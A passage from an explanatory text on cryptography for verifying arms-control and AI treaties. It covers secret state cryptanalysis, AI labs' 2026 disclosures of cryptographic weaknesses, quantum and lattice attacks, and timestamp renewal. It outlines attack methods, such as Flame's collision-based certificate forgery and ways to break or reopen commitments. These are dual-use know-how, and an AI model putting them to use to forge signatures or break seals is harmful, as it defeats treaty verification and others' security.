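With the keys 5 and 4, message 2 becomes 7, then 5, then 1. Message 3 becomes 6, then 2, then 6. An attacker who sees the results 1 and 6 XORs them, which cancels the second key and gives 7, the difference between the table's two outputs. The messages differ by 1, so they entered the table as 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 6 and 7. The outputs of these pairs differ by 2, 6, 3 and 7. Only the last pair gives 7, so message 2 entered the table as 6 or 7, and the first key is 4 or 5. Real ciphers repeat such steps many times, and the attacker follows the most likely differences from one step to the next.

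IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977, but did not explain how it had chosen the cipher's tables. The NSA had reviewed the design, so outsiders suspected a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the tables resist unusually well. Their best attack on the full DES needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which was hardly practical, whereas eight were enough to break the first version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM wrote that the DES designers had known about the attack since 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept their design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

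This secret knowledge made the American standard stronger and left foreign ciphers exposed. But the NSA had also convinced IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key by brute force in less than three days. The designers seem to have missed *linear cryptanalysis*, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It works somewhat better against DES than differential cryptanalysis does, and the tables show no sign of protection against it.

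GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was once ahead of public researchers in inventing ciphers. In 1970 its employee James Ellis proposed that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the RSA cipher that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, twenty years after the method became public.

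Two other cases involve hash functions, which many commitments rely on to be binding. In 1995 the NSA added a single bit rotation to SHA, the hash function it had designed for a 1993 standard, without explaining the flaw this corrected. Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version in 1998.

The other is Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. Flame posed as a Windows update by using a forged Microsoft certificate. A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a key, and the signature covers only the statement's hash. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, got Microsoft's licensing service to sign the harmless one, and moved the signature to the other. A state could cheat in the same way by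 preparing two warhead declarations with the same hash and sealing both at once.

The cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's forged certificate and found traces of an unpublished collision method. But he and two colleagues had published a method with the same effect in 2007, and the certificate dates from 2010. Flame therefore proves that somebody did original secret research, but not that they were ahead of published research. The forgery worked because Microsoft was still signing with MD5 years after cryptographers had broken it.

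| Discovery | Known in secret | Public equivalent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA-type cipher | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | By 1995 | 1998 | At least 3 years |
| Flame's MD5 collisions | By 2010 | 2007 | None proven |

These figures cannot give an average for present leads, because the list omits attacks that are still secret. It contains only cases in which public researchers caught up and somebody later revealed the secret work, or in which a victim found evidence of it. Public cryptography has grown enormously since the 1970s, which should shorten leads, but nobody outside the agencies can check whether it has.

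The cases show that one side can be many years ahead and that outsiders may misjudge its lead. Critics of DES suspected sabotage in the same tables that its designers had used secret knowledge to strengthen. Detection also depends on how a state uses its attack. Flame left a forged certificate for Stevens to study, whereas a state that secretly reads another's sealed declaration leaves no evidence.

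### The undisclosed findings of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the American government of recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. It urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators to remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms.

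The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and that the discovery was unrelated to the attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published that week. He expected any exploitation to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

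On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and again named no algorithm. They said the American post-quantum standards were unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

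The standards use the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions internally, so a serious weakness in either would probably have affected them too. This suggests the findings concern older public-key methods rather than hashes. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). His advice is a precaution and does not confirm what the labs found. If elliptic curves are affected, so are Groth16, PLONK with KZG commitments, Bulletproofs and the published proofs for language models.

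Accounts differ on how far the government has stopped the research. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google's work came to a standstill in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether every lab complied. In their own statement, the companies announced restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause.

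VandeHei also reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The two people told Reuters that the NSA is considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

### What a treaty partner can believe

Suppose the United States and China had already agreed to verify limits on AI training with proofs based on elliptic curves. After December 2026, China would know that AI companies had given the American government, which includes the NSA, at least one undisclosed weakness. American officials might assure China that the treaty's curve was safe, but they would say the same if they were using the weakness to forge proofs.

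The United States could not settle the matter by revealing what the companies had found, because China would still wonder what else the Americans knew. A state can prove that it has an attack but not that it has none. In a toy group modulo 23 with base 5, for example, China could choose the public key 17 and ask for the exponent, which is 7. In a group of realistic size, a correct answer would prove that the Americans could compute discrete logarithms there. Failing to answer would prove nothing, since a state with a method could refuse to use it. The Americans have the same problem, because they cannot know what Chinese laboratories have found.

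In a treaty with many members, such knowledge may also be shared mainly among allies. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, and several companies know something about it, while most governments have only the public statements. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that those who know about the discovery have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. A non-aligned member of the treaty therefore could not easily get an independent opinion on its own algorithms.

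### Telling the partner, keeping the secret or sharing a review

The case for secrecy is strongest while vulnerable systems remain in use. A published method could help criminals and hostile governments attack equipment that its owners cannot replace quickly. Many countries also have recordings of each other's encrypted messages, so telling a treaty partner how the attack works might let it read decades of correspondence unrelated to the treaty. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work for this purpose. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results.

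Secrecy is worth less if the other side will soon make the same discovery. One person who spoke to Reuters cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. According to Geo News, Christopher Soghoian said the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could freely do the work Americans could not.

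In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026), one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, distinguishes delaying publication from slowing research. She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond, but argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving open attack. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. But her argument is particularly strong for treaties, because a pause at the AI companies does not stop secret research in government agencies. It could therefore widen the gap between what agencies know and what a treaty partner can learn from published work.

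A state that finds an attack can tell its partner to stop using the algorithm without saying why, as the NSA did when it changed SHA. The warning still reveals that an attack exists, which tells researchers which algorithm to study. A treaty could reduce this leak by letting either side retire any algorithm without explanation and by replacing some algorithms on a fixed schedule. A request would then not necessarily mean that someone had found a weakness. The right to retire algorithms only helps if the state that finds the attack wants to protect the treaty, because a state that intends to exploit the attack will not make a request.

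A joint review body would have the same limitation, since it could assess only the attacks that governments chose to submit. A partial precedent is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers to whom Anthropic gave its lattice results before publishing them. Matishak and Martin report that the American government also saw those results in advance. But Anthropic already meant to publish them. If American and Chinese experts examined a secret attack together, each could report it to their own government, so neither government is likely to submit its most valuable discoveries.

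Such a body would be more useful if it looked for weaknesses itself. The two states could give it computing time and strong AI models, have it attack every algorithm in the treaty, and require it to report anything it found to both governments at the same time. This would not reveal either side's existing secrets, but it would shorten the time that only one side knew them. The sensible combination is to warn the partner which algorithms to abandon, delay publishing the method until both sides have replaced them, and keep joint research going throughout. None of this protects a state whose partner has decided to cheat, so the design of the verification system has to limit the harm.

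### Different assumptions and larger margins

A second proof system helps only if it depends on different mathematics from the first. Adding a second elliptic-curve proof to a zkLoRA proof would add little, because a secret method for discrete logarithms could break both. A hash-based proof would be a better second proof. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. Public-key methods need problems with a precise algebraic structure, which gives an attacker more to work with than the deliberately irregular mixing in a hash function. Still, a state with much better AI than its rival would probably search for weaknesses in both kinds of scheme, so the risks are not independent.

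Larger parameters protect against an attack that only partly reduces the difficulty of a problem. Suppose that one state secretly finds a way to reduce the work of finding hash collisions to its square root. For a 256-bit hash, the work falls from 2¹²⁸ hashes to 2⁶⁴, which the world's Bitcoin miners together compute in well under a second. For a 512-bit hash, it falls from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸, which would take the same miners about ten billion years. The larger hash adds only 32 bytes to each commitment.

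Goldwasser also recommends choosing key sizes that leave a margin for better attacks, and the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade. But larger keys give little protection against an efficient attack. If the work grew as the cube of the key length, doubling the length would make the attack only eight times slower.

### Guarantees that need no hard problem

Some guarantees hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so no secret discovery can weaken them. Cryptographers call them *statistical* if they allow a negligible chance of failure and *perfect* if they allow none. Washington and Moscow relied on such a guarantee in 1963, when they encrypted their new hotline with one-time tapes. A one-time tape supplies a fresh random symbol to add to each symbol of a message, so an eavesdropper without the tape learns only the message's length. Each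 government made its own tapes and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Neither had to reveal a cipher or trust the other's.

A commitment cannot give both sides this kind of protection. If it is perfectly hiding, any possible warhead count could have produced the published value, so a state with enough computing power could find an opening for a different count. Negotiators therefore have to choose which side's protection will depend on a problem being hard to compute.

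The Pedersen commitment to three warheads illustrates the choice. The state used the bases 2 and 13 and the random number 4 to publish 2³ × 13⁴, which is 6 modulo 23. It could also publish 2⁴, which is 16, to fix the random number. The state then couldn't open the commitment as five warheads, even if it knew that 13 is 2⁷. But a verifier who knows that 13 is 2⁷ could compute 13⁴ as 16⁷, which is 18, divide 6 by 18 to get 8, and recognise 8 as 2³, which reveals the three warheads.

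| Published values | What a secret method for discrete logarithms allows |
|---|---|
| 6 | The prover can change the count, but the verifier cannot read it |
| 16 and 6 | The verifier can read the count, but the prover cannot change it |

For a warhead declaration, the commitment with a long random number described in the last section is usually the better choice. It hides the count statistically, so the inspected state does not have to worry about what the other side's codebreakers know. The verifier still has to worry about the inspected state's codebreakers, but it can insist on large hashes.

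Physical separation can protect both sides at once. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson showed that two provers who cannot communicate during the proof can give zero-knowledge proofs without relying on any hard problem. Suppose two officers from the inspected state agree on a random number, 300, and go to separate rooms. The inspector gives the first officer a random number, 17. To commit to 42 warheads, this officer answers 17 × 42 + 300, which is 8 modulo the prime 503. The answer reveals nothing about the 42 because the inspector does not know the 300.

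Later the second officer reveals 42 and 300, and the inspector repeats the calculation. To claim 30 warheads instead, the second officer would have to replace 300 with 1, since 17 × 30 + 1 also leaves 8. He would need the inspector's 17 to work that out, and only the first of the two officers has seen it. A guess succeeds about once in 503 attempts, and a larger prime makes the chance negligible.

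The inspector has to be sure that the officers cannot communicate until the second one has answered. This is feasible for an hour-long inspection but would be very hard to guarantee for a declaration that must stay sealed for twenty years.

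## What a later break undoes, with quantum computers as the main case

An attack that neither side can carry out when a treaty begins can still do harm decades later. Suppose the United States and Russia adopt elliptic-curve cryptography for warhead declarations in 2027, and in 2045 somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to compute discrete logarithms on the curves. The damage depends on which of the cryptography's guarantees are still needed in 2045.

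### The same break at different dates

Proofs remain convincing to a verifier who checked them before the break. If Russia proved in 2030 that a warhead's records followed the rules, forging that proof would have required a quantum computer able to break the proof system in 2030. American officials know when they received the proof, so the break does not change their conclusion unless they suspect that Russia secretly built such a computer early. A country that first sees the proof in 2046 has no such assurance, because anyone with such a computer could have forged the proof by then.

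Commitments that are still sealed can stop being binding. Suppose Russia used a Pedersen commitment in 2027 to fix a count of 42 warheads and must open it in 2047. After a break in 2045, Russia can compute the exponent that relates the two bases and open the commitment as 30. Counts that Russia opened before the break are safe because the Americans have already read them.

Once an encryption scheme is breakable, an adversary that can break it can read any messages it recorded earlier, however old they are. If Moscow sent Washington an encrypted list of storage sites in 2027, a third country that recorded the message could read it in 2045, even if Moscow had since re-encrypted the original. The list might be out of date by then, but a warhead design would still be sensitive. Matishak and Martin report that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt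 later.

After a break, old signatures no longer prove who signed. In the first ElGamal example, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can get the signing key 7 from the public key 17. After 2045, the United States could forge a Russian declaration dated 2027, and Russia could dismiss its real declaration as a forgery. To prevent this, the two governments can hash each signed document when they receive it and deposit the hash with several other countries. A forger in 2045 would then have to find a different document with the same hash. The hash has to cover the signature as well as the text, or it would show only that the text existed in 2027.

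### Why no commitment is safe on both sides for ever

As the last section showed, a prover with unlimited computing power can open a perfectly hiding commitment to any count. Allowing a tiny chance of failure does not help. To keep a verifier with unlimited computing power from learning anything useful, commitments to 42 warheads and commitments to 30 must produce each value about equally often, so almost every value that Russia could publish for 42 is also a possible value for 30. The two officers in separate rooms avoided this problem only because the second one never saw the inspector's random number.

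Designers therefore have to choose which guarantee a later break can destroy. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum attack destroys the binding of Pedersen commitments but the hiding of ElGamal commitments, which publish a second value like the 16 in the last section. For declarations that must stay sealed for decades, losing binding is usually less harmful, because the parties can replace an ageing commitment while it still binds but cannot take back a secret that someone has stored.

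### How Shor's algorithm finds the exponent

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that computes discrete logarithms efficiently. The Pedersen commitment with bases 2 and 13 modulo 23 shows how it works. The secret exponent is 7, since 13 is 2⁷, and the commitment 6 has eleven possible openings:

| Warheads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
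| Random number | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Each extra warhead raises the random number by 3 modulo 11. One more warhead adds 1 to the total exponent, and the change in the random number has to cancel it. Anyone who knows the step is 3 can therefore work out that the exponent is 7, because 1 + 7 × 3 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. An ordinary computer can find the step only by finding two openings of the same commitment, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts on a 256-bit curve.

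A quantum computer starts with a *superposition*, a state that combines all 121 pairs of a warhead count and a random number. It computes the commitment for the whole superposition, then measures the result. The measurement gives one commitment at random, say 6, and leaves a superposition of the eleven pairs in the table. Measuring the pairs now would reveal only one of them, which would be useless.

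Instead, the machine applies a *quantum Fourier transform*, which makes the pairs interfere like waves, so that results inconsistent with their regular spacing cancel out. A measurement then gives two numbers, and the second is always 7 times the first modulo 11. If the numbers are 3 and 10, an ordinary computer divides 10 by 3 modulo 11 and gets 7. The attempt fails only if both numbers are 0, which almost never happens at realistic sizes.

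Elliptic curves lose more security to quantum computers than ordinary primes do. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that nobody knows a method like the number field sieve for elliptic curves in general. Designers could therefore use much shorter numbers with curves, and breaking cryptography with shorter numbers takes a smaller quantum computer.

Pairings give no protection against quantum computers. Shor's algorithm works on any group whose elements the computer can multiply, including the curves that pairings use and the group that contains their results.

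### One computation on the public parameters

The owner of a large quantum computer could recover τ from a ceremony's published values, as could a state with a secret method for discrete logarithms. The owner could then forge proofs on a laptop, without using the quantum computer again. Babbush and colleagues call this an *on-setup attack*, because one computation on fixed public parameters gives the attacker a back door that works from then on.

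An honest ceremony does not protect the parameters from a quantum computer. All 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's parameters went into a single τ, and computing one discrete logarithm recovers it. If a new member added its own secret, an attacker would only have to run the computer once more. With Groth16, the logarithm that reveals δ is enough to forge a proof. Babbush and colleagues also list Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs as vulnerable, although nobody ever knew a secret behind their bases.

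Two states that make parameters for each other's proofs have the same problem, because each has to send its parameters to the state that might cheat. Sending new parameters for every inspection would help only if the prover had to answer before it could finish the quantum computation. Google estimates that computation would take about 20 minutes, but the warhead passport prototype took almost 33 minutes to make an honest proof.

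Forgeries could also go unnoticed. Babbush and colleagues describe how a thief could withdraw more money than they had deposited in Tornado Cash, a service that hides payments, and nobody would know until the balance reached zero. Warhead declarations have no shared balance to run out, so inspectors would have to find a missing or surplus warhead themselves.

### How large the machine has to be

*Qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone, so designers combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable *logical* qubit. The running time depends mainly on the number of *Toffoli gates*, the basic operation that needs the most resources. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google Quantum AI, published two designs for attacking the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. They compared these designs with the best earlier ones, by Chevignard and colleagues and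 by Litinski.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Chevignard and colleagues | 1,100 | Over 100 billion |
| Litinski | Over 2,200 | About 200 million |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million |

Google's designs would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes. Litinski's design, for a machine that uses photons as qubits, needed about nine million. Google's figures assume a scaled-up version of its existing chips, with superconducting qubits that connect only to their neighbours and make an error in about one operation in a thousand. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms run a hundred to a thousand times more slowly. That matters to a thief who has to intercept a Bitcoin payment within minutes, but it matters little for treaty parameters, which stay the same for years, because even a thousandfold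 slowdown would turn 23 minutes into only about 16 days.

These estimates are for Bitcoin's curve, which has no useful pairing. Groth16 and KZG need a pairing, so they use other curves, which the estimates do not directly cover. Google's designs need about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the prime. If the same ratio held for the 381-bit curve behind Ethereum's KZG parameters, an attack would take roughly 1,700 logical qubits.

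Google withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. The team committed to its secret circuit with a SHA-256 hash and used the circuit to generate 9,000 test cases. It then proved that the circuit adds points on the curve correctly in those tests. The proof's last step uses Groth16, which the attack would break. The proof is still good evidence for anyone who saw it in 2026, unless someone already had a large quantum computer by then.

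The secret did not last, because in June 2026 Schrottenloher published circuits for the same step in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. According to the news site PostQuantum, they use about 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates than Google's and about 1.5 per cent more qubits. Craig Gidney, one of the Google team, wrote that the main technique had been visible in a paper the team published in October 2025.

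Luo, Yang and colleagues reduced the memory for this step again in July with *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026). According to PostQuantum, their circuit needs about three qubits per bit of the prime instead of five, plus a small overhead. That comes to a little over 816 qubits for a 256-bit prime. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* that by October there was an 893-qubit version that stayed within Google's published gate count.

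Nobody has built a machine of this size. Matishak and Martin cite experts who think quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories. But the estimates have fallen quickly, and a treaty meant to last 30 years has to allow for further progress in algorithms and hardware.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires the American government's most important systems to use post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the whole migration. It makes sense to put key exchange first, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer, but cannot forge signatures until then. The deadlines Matishak and Martin describe concern encryption and signatures, so negotiators would have to set their own dates for retiring elliptic-curve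 commitments and proofs.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and what followed

Better mathematics could also break a treaty's cryptography, even without a quantum computer. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is some fixed positive fraction.

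*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm replaces the exponent n with a constant times n × log log n ÷ √(log n). If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would save nothing at 65,536 variables and would need 2²⁵⁶ variables to halve the exponent. The post also notes that the algorithm brings no improvement for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

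*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that little of the theory built on the refuted hypothesis must be abandoned. A weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out any method whose exponent is n raised to a fixed power below 1, is still plausible. Many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with very slightly smaller exponents.

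Cryptographers soon applied the new methods to their own problems. At the end of October, researchers in Bochum published an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that runs on ordinary computers, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. For a b-bit curve, the exponent in its running time is a constant times b ÷ (log b)^(1/4), whereas all earlier general methods took fully exponential time. But if the constant is 1, the new algorithm needs about 2¹⁵² steps for P-256, the American standard 256-bit curve, which is more than the 2¹²⁸ steps of the old attack.

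A team at Zhejiang University followed in November with a version that uses no random choices, and people on social media claimed that elliptic-curve signatures were broken. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through the method for P-256 and found that one step alone would take far longer than the old attack. He saw no reason to lower the curve's estimated security of about 128 bits, though he did not rule out a faster variant.

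These algorithms matter for every proof system that needs discrete logarithms to be hard, including Groth16, PLONK with KZG commitments, Bulletproofs and the published proofs for language models. None of these systems has become easier to break at the sizes in use. The practical lesson is that a new line of attack can appear suddenly. For decades no efficient general attack on elliptic curves was known, and then an unrelated result about logic puzzles opened a new line of attack within days.

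Hash-based proofs are in a better position. Describing SHA-256 as a logic puzzle takes tens of thousands of variables, whereas an attacker who guesses a 256-bit input has only 256 unknown bits to try. The new algorithm's saving on the larger number is far too small to make it faster than guessing.

### Lattices with too much structure

Most of the new American post-quantum standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), is to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. In a toy version modulo 23, the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and the exact equations are 4 × 3 − 7 × 5 = 0 and 7 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 18. The public version replaces 0 and 18 with 1 and 17, so an attacker who solves the equations in the usual way gets the wrong answer. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors make the secret extremely hard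 to find.

The second equation reuses the 4 and 7 from the first. In such a *structured* lattice, one row of numbers determines many others, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. An *unstructured* lattice has fresh random numbers in every row, so it is less efficient but gives an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, about n to the power log n, where n is the size of each structured block. This grows far more slowly than the exponential time of earlier attacks. For n = 256, as in the encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which sounds feasible, but it leaves out constants and the number of blocks, and both affect the exponent.

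CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the panel of outside cryptographers that saw the work in advance, estimates that the attack would actually need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would be much faster, though still far too slow to be practical. The new attack's main advantage is that the number of operations it needs grows slowly as n increases. This does not help against the standards' stronger versions, which add blocks and keep n at 256.

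CIRG expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether any will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer operations. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that NIST has chosen a backup encryption standard, HQC, that does not use lattices, and that three more papers Anthropic released the same day strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices.

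*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry could cause more harm than the attack. Governments exchanging declarations that must stay secret for 50 years have more reason for caution, and could encrypt them with ML-KEM and HQC together so that an attacker would have to break both.

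Other results in 2026 gave attacks on lattice problems that don't need a quantum computer. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n + o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a method that solves some unstructured problems in slightly less than exponential time, using barely more equations than unknowns. It does not directly apply to ML-KEM. After the refutation in October, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write out a similar attack on structured lattices in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. The document says the method helps only at astronomical sizes and claims no practical attack.

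One supposed break was wrong. Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved lattice problems in polynomial time, but by mid-August three researchers had proved that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work, according to PostQuantum's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Treaty parties need a way to assess such announcements before they abandon a cryptographic algorithm.

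The lattice results matter to a treaty mainly because its messages would rely on ML-KEM for encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The results also matter for newer proof systems built on structured lattices. They do not affect hash-based or elliptic-curve proofs, though a far smaller quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve ones.

### Old RSA keys and new designs

Short RSA keys are a problem even without a quantum computer. NIST stopped allowing 1024-bit RSA keys for new government signatures after 2013 because it judged them too weak. A break of such keys would threaten archives signed with them, but not the soundness of Groth16, PLONK, Bulletproofs or hash-based proofs, which do not use RSA. A government that kept inspection records from the 2000s with 1024-bit signatures should secure the records' dates while people still accept them as genuine.

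New designs can fail even if the mathematics they rely on is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search published schemes for flaws and broke eight of them. One was a lattice-based commitment that can be opened to any message. A state using it could have committed to a count of 42 warheads and immediately opened the commitment as 30, without a quantum computer. In all eight schemes, the fault was in the construction, not in the hard problem it relied on. Replacing Pedersen commitments with a recent post-quantum scheme could therefore remove the binding property that the change was meant to preserve.

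### What a quantum computer does to hashes

A quantum computer has only a general search method to use against hashes. Lov Grover published the method in 1996, and it searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A cheating prover could use it to look for challenges that would let a false Fiat–Shamir proof pass. For a proof with 128 bits of security, the search would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸.

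Even 2⁶⁴ hashes are out of reach. A quantum computer that calculated SHA-256 in one microsecond, an assumption Babbush and colleagues call fantastical, would need about 585,000 years to do them. Grover's method also gains little from extra machines, since a million would be only a thousand times faster than one. In a live exchange, the prover cannot search in private.

Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash takes about 2⁸⁵ quantum steps in theory, but the known method also needs a quantum memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries. Two governments that want a wider margin could use a 512-bit hash, which raises both figures to about 2¹⁷¹.

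The secrecy of hash-based proofs is less certain over a long period. Each proof contains hashes of many values that the prover never opens, and random numbers of ordinary length hide those values only while the hash function is secure. If someone broke the function badly enough in 2060, a verifier that had kept the proofs might recover training data or warhead counts. A Groth16 proof made with properly checked parameters stays secret even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A quantum computer will break Groth16's soundness, but a state that cares most about secrecy could still reasonably prefer it, as long as the other side checks every proof before such a machine exists.

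## Renewing commitments and proofs over decades

Arms treaties often last longer than the cryptographic algorithms that would have to protect them. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear weapons, ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which took it to February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, has unlimited duration (CTBTO, 2023).

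| Algorithm | Introduced | Serious warning | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 |
| 1024-bit RSA | Common by the late 1990s | 2003 | None published by 2020, when the record was 829 bits |

For MD5 and SHA-1, a break means a collision. The RSA warning was Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer's estimate that a machine costing about $10 million could factor a 1024-bit key within a year. MD5 users had eight years' notice and SHA-1 users had twelve, which is long enough to change algorithms but much shorter than the life of a permanent treaty. Governments would therefore have to replace algorithms while sealed declarations still depended on them.

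### Proving when a document existed

Renewal relies on *timestamps*, which are evidence that a file existed by a certain date. If a service issues certificates that only sign a file's hash and the date, anyone who steals its signing key can back-date documents. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes including in each certificate a hash of the one before, so that nobody can insert an entry later, even with the service's help.

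The chain still needs a fixed point that everyone can see. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested combining many documents in a hash tree and printing the top hash in a newspaper, which libraries keep on microfilm. The company Surety has run such a service since 1995 and prints its hashes in the *New York Times*. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) calls Surety's chain of hashes the longest-running. Two treaty partners could print their own hashes in newspapers in both capitals, so that a forger would have to alter copies in libraries around the world.

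Timestamps also weaken over time because they depend on a hash function. The 1991 paper suggested renewing an old certificate by timestamping it under a new system, which Bayer and colleagues acknowledged was a mistake. With the earlier toy hash, the remainder after division by 7, documents 10 and 17 both hash to 3. The certificate for document 10 states that a document with the hash 3 existed in 2027. If the new system stamps only the certificate, a forger can later substitute document 17, and both certificates will still match.

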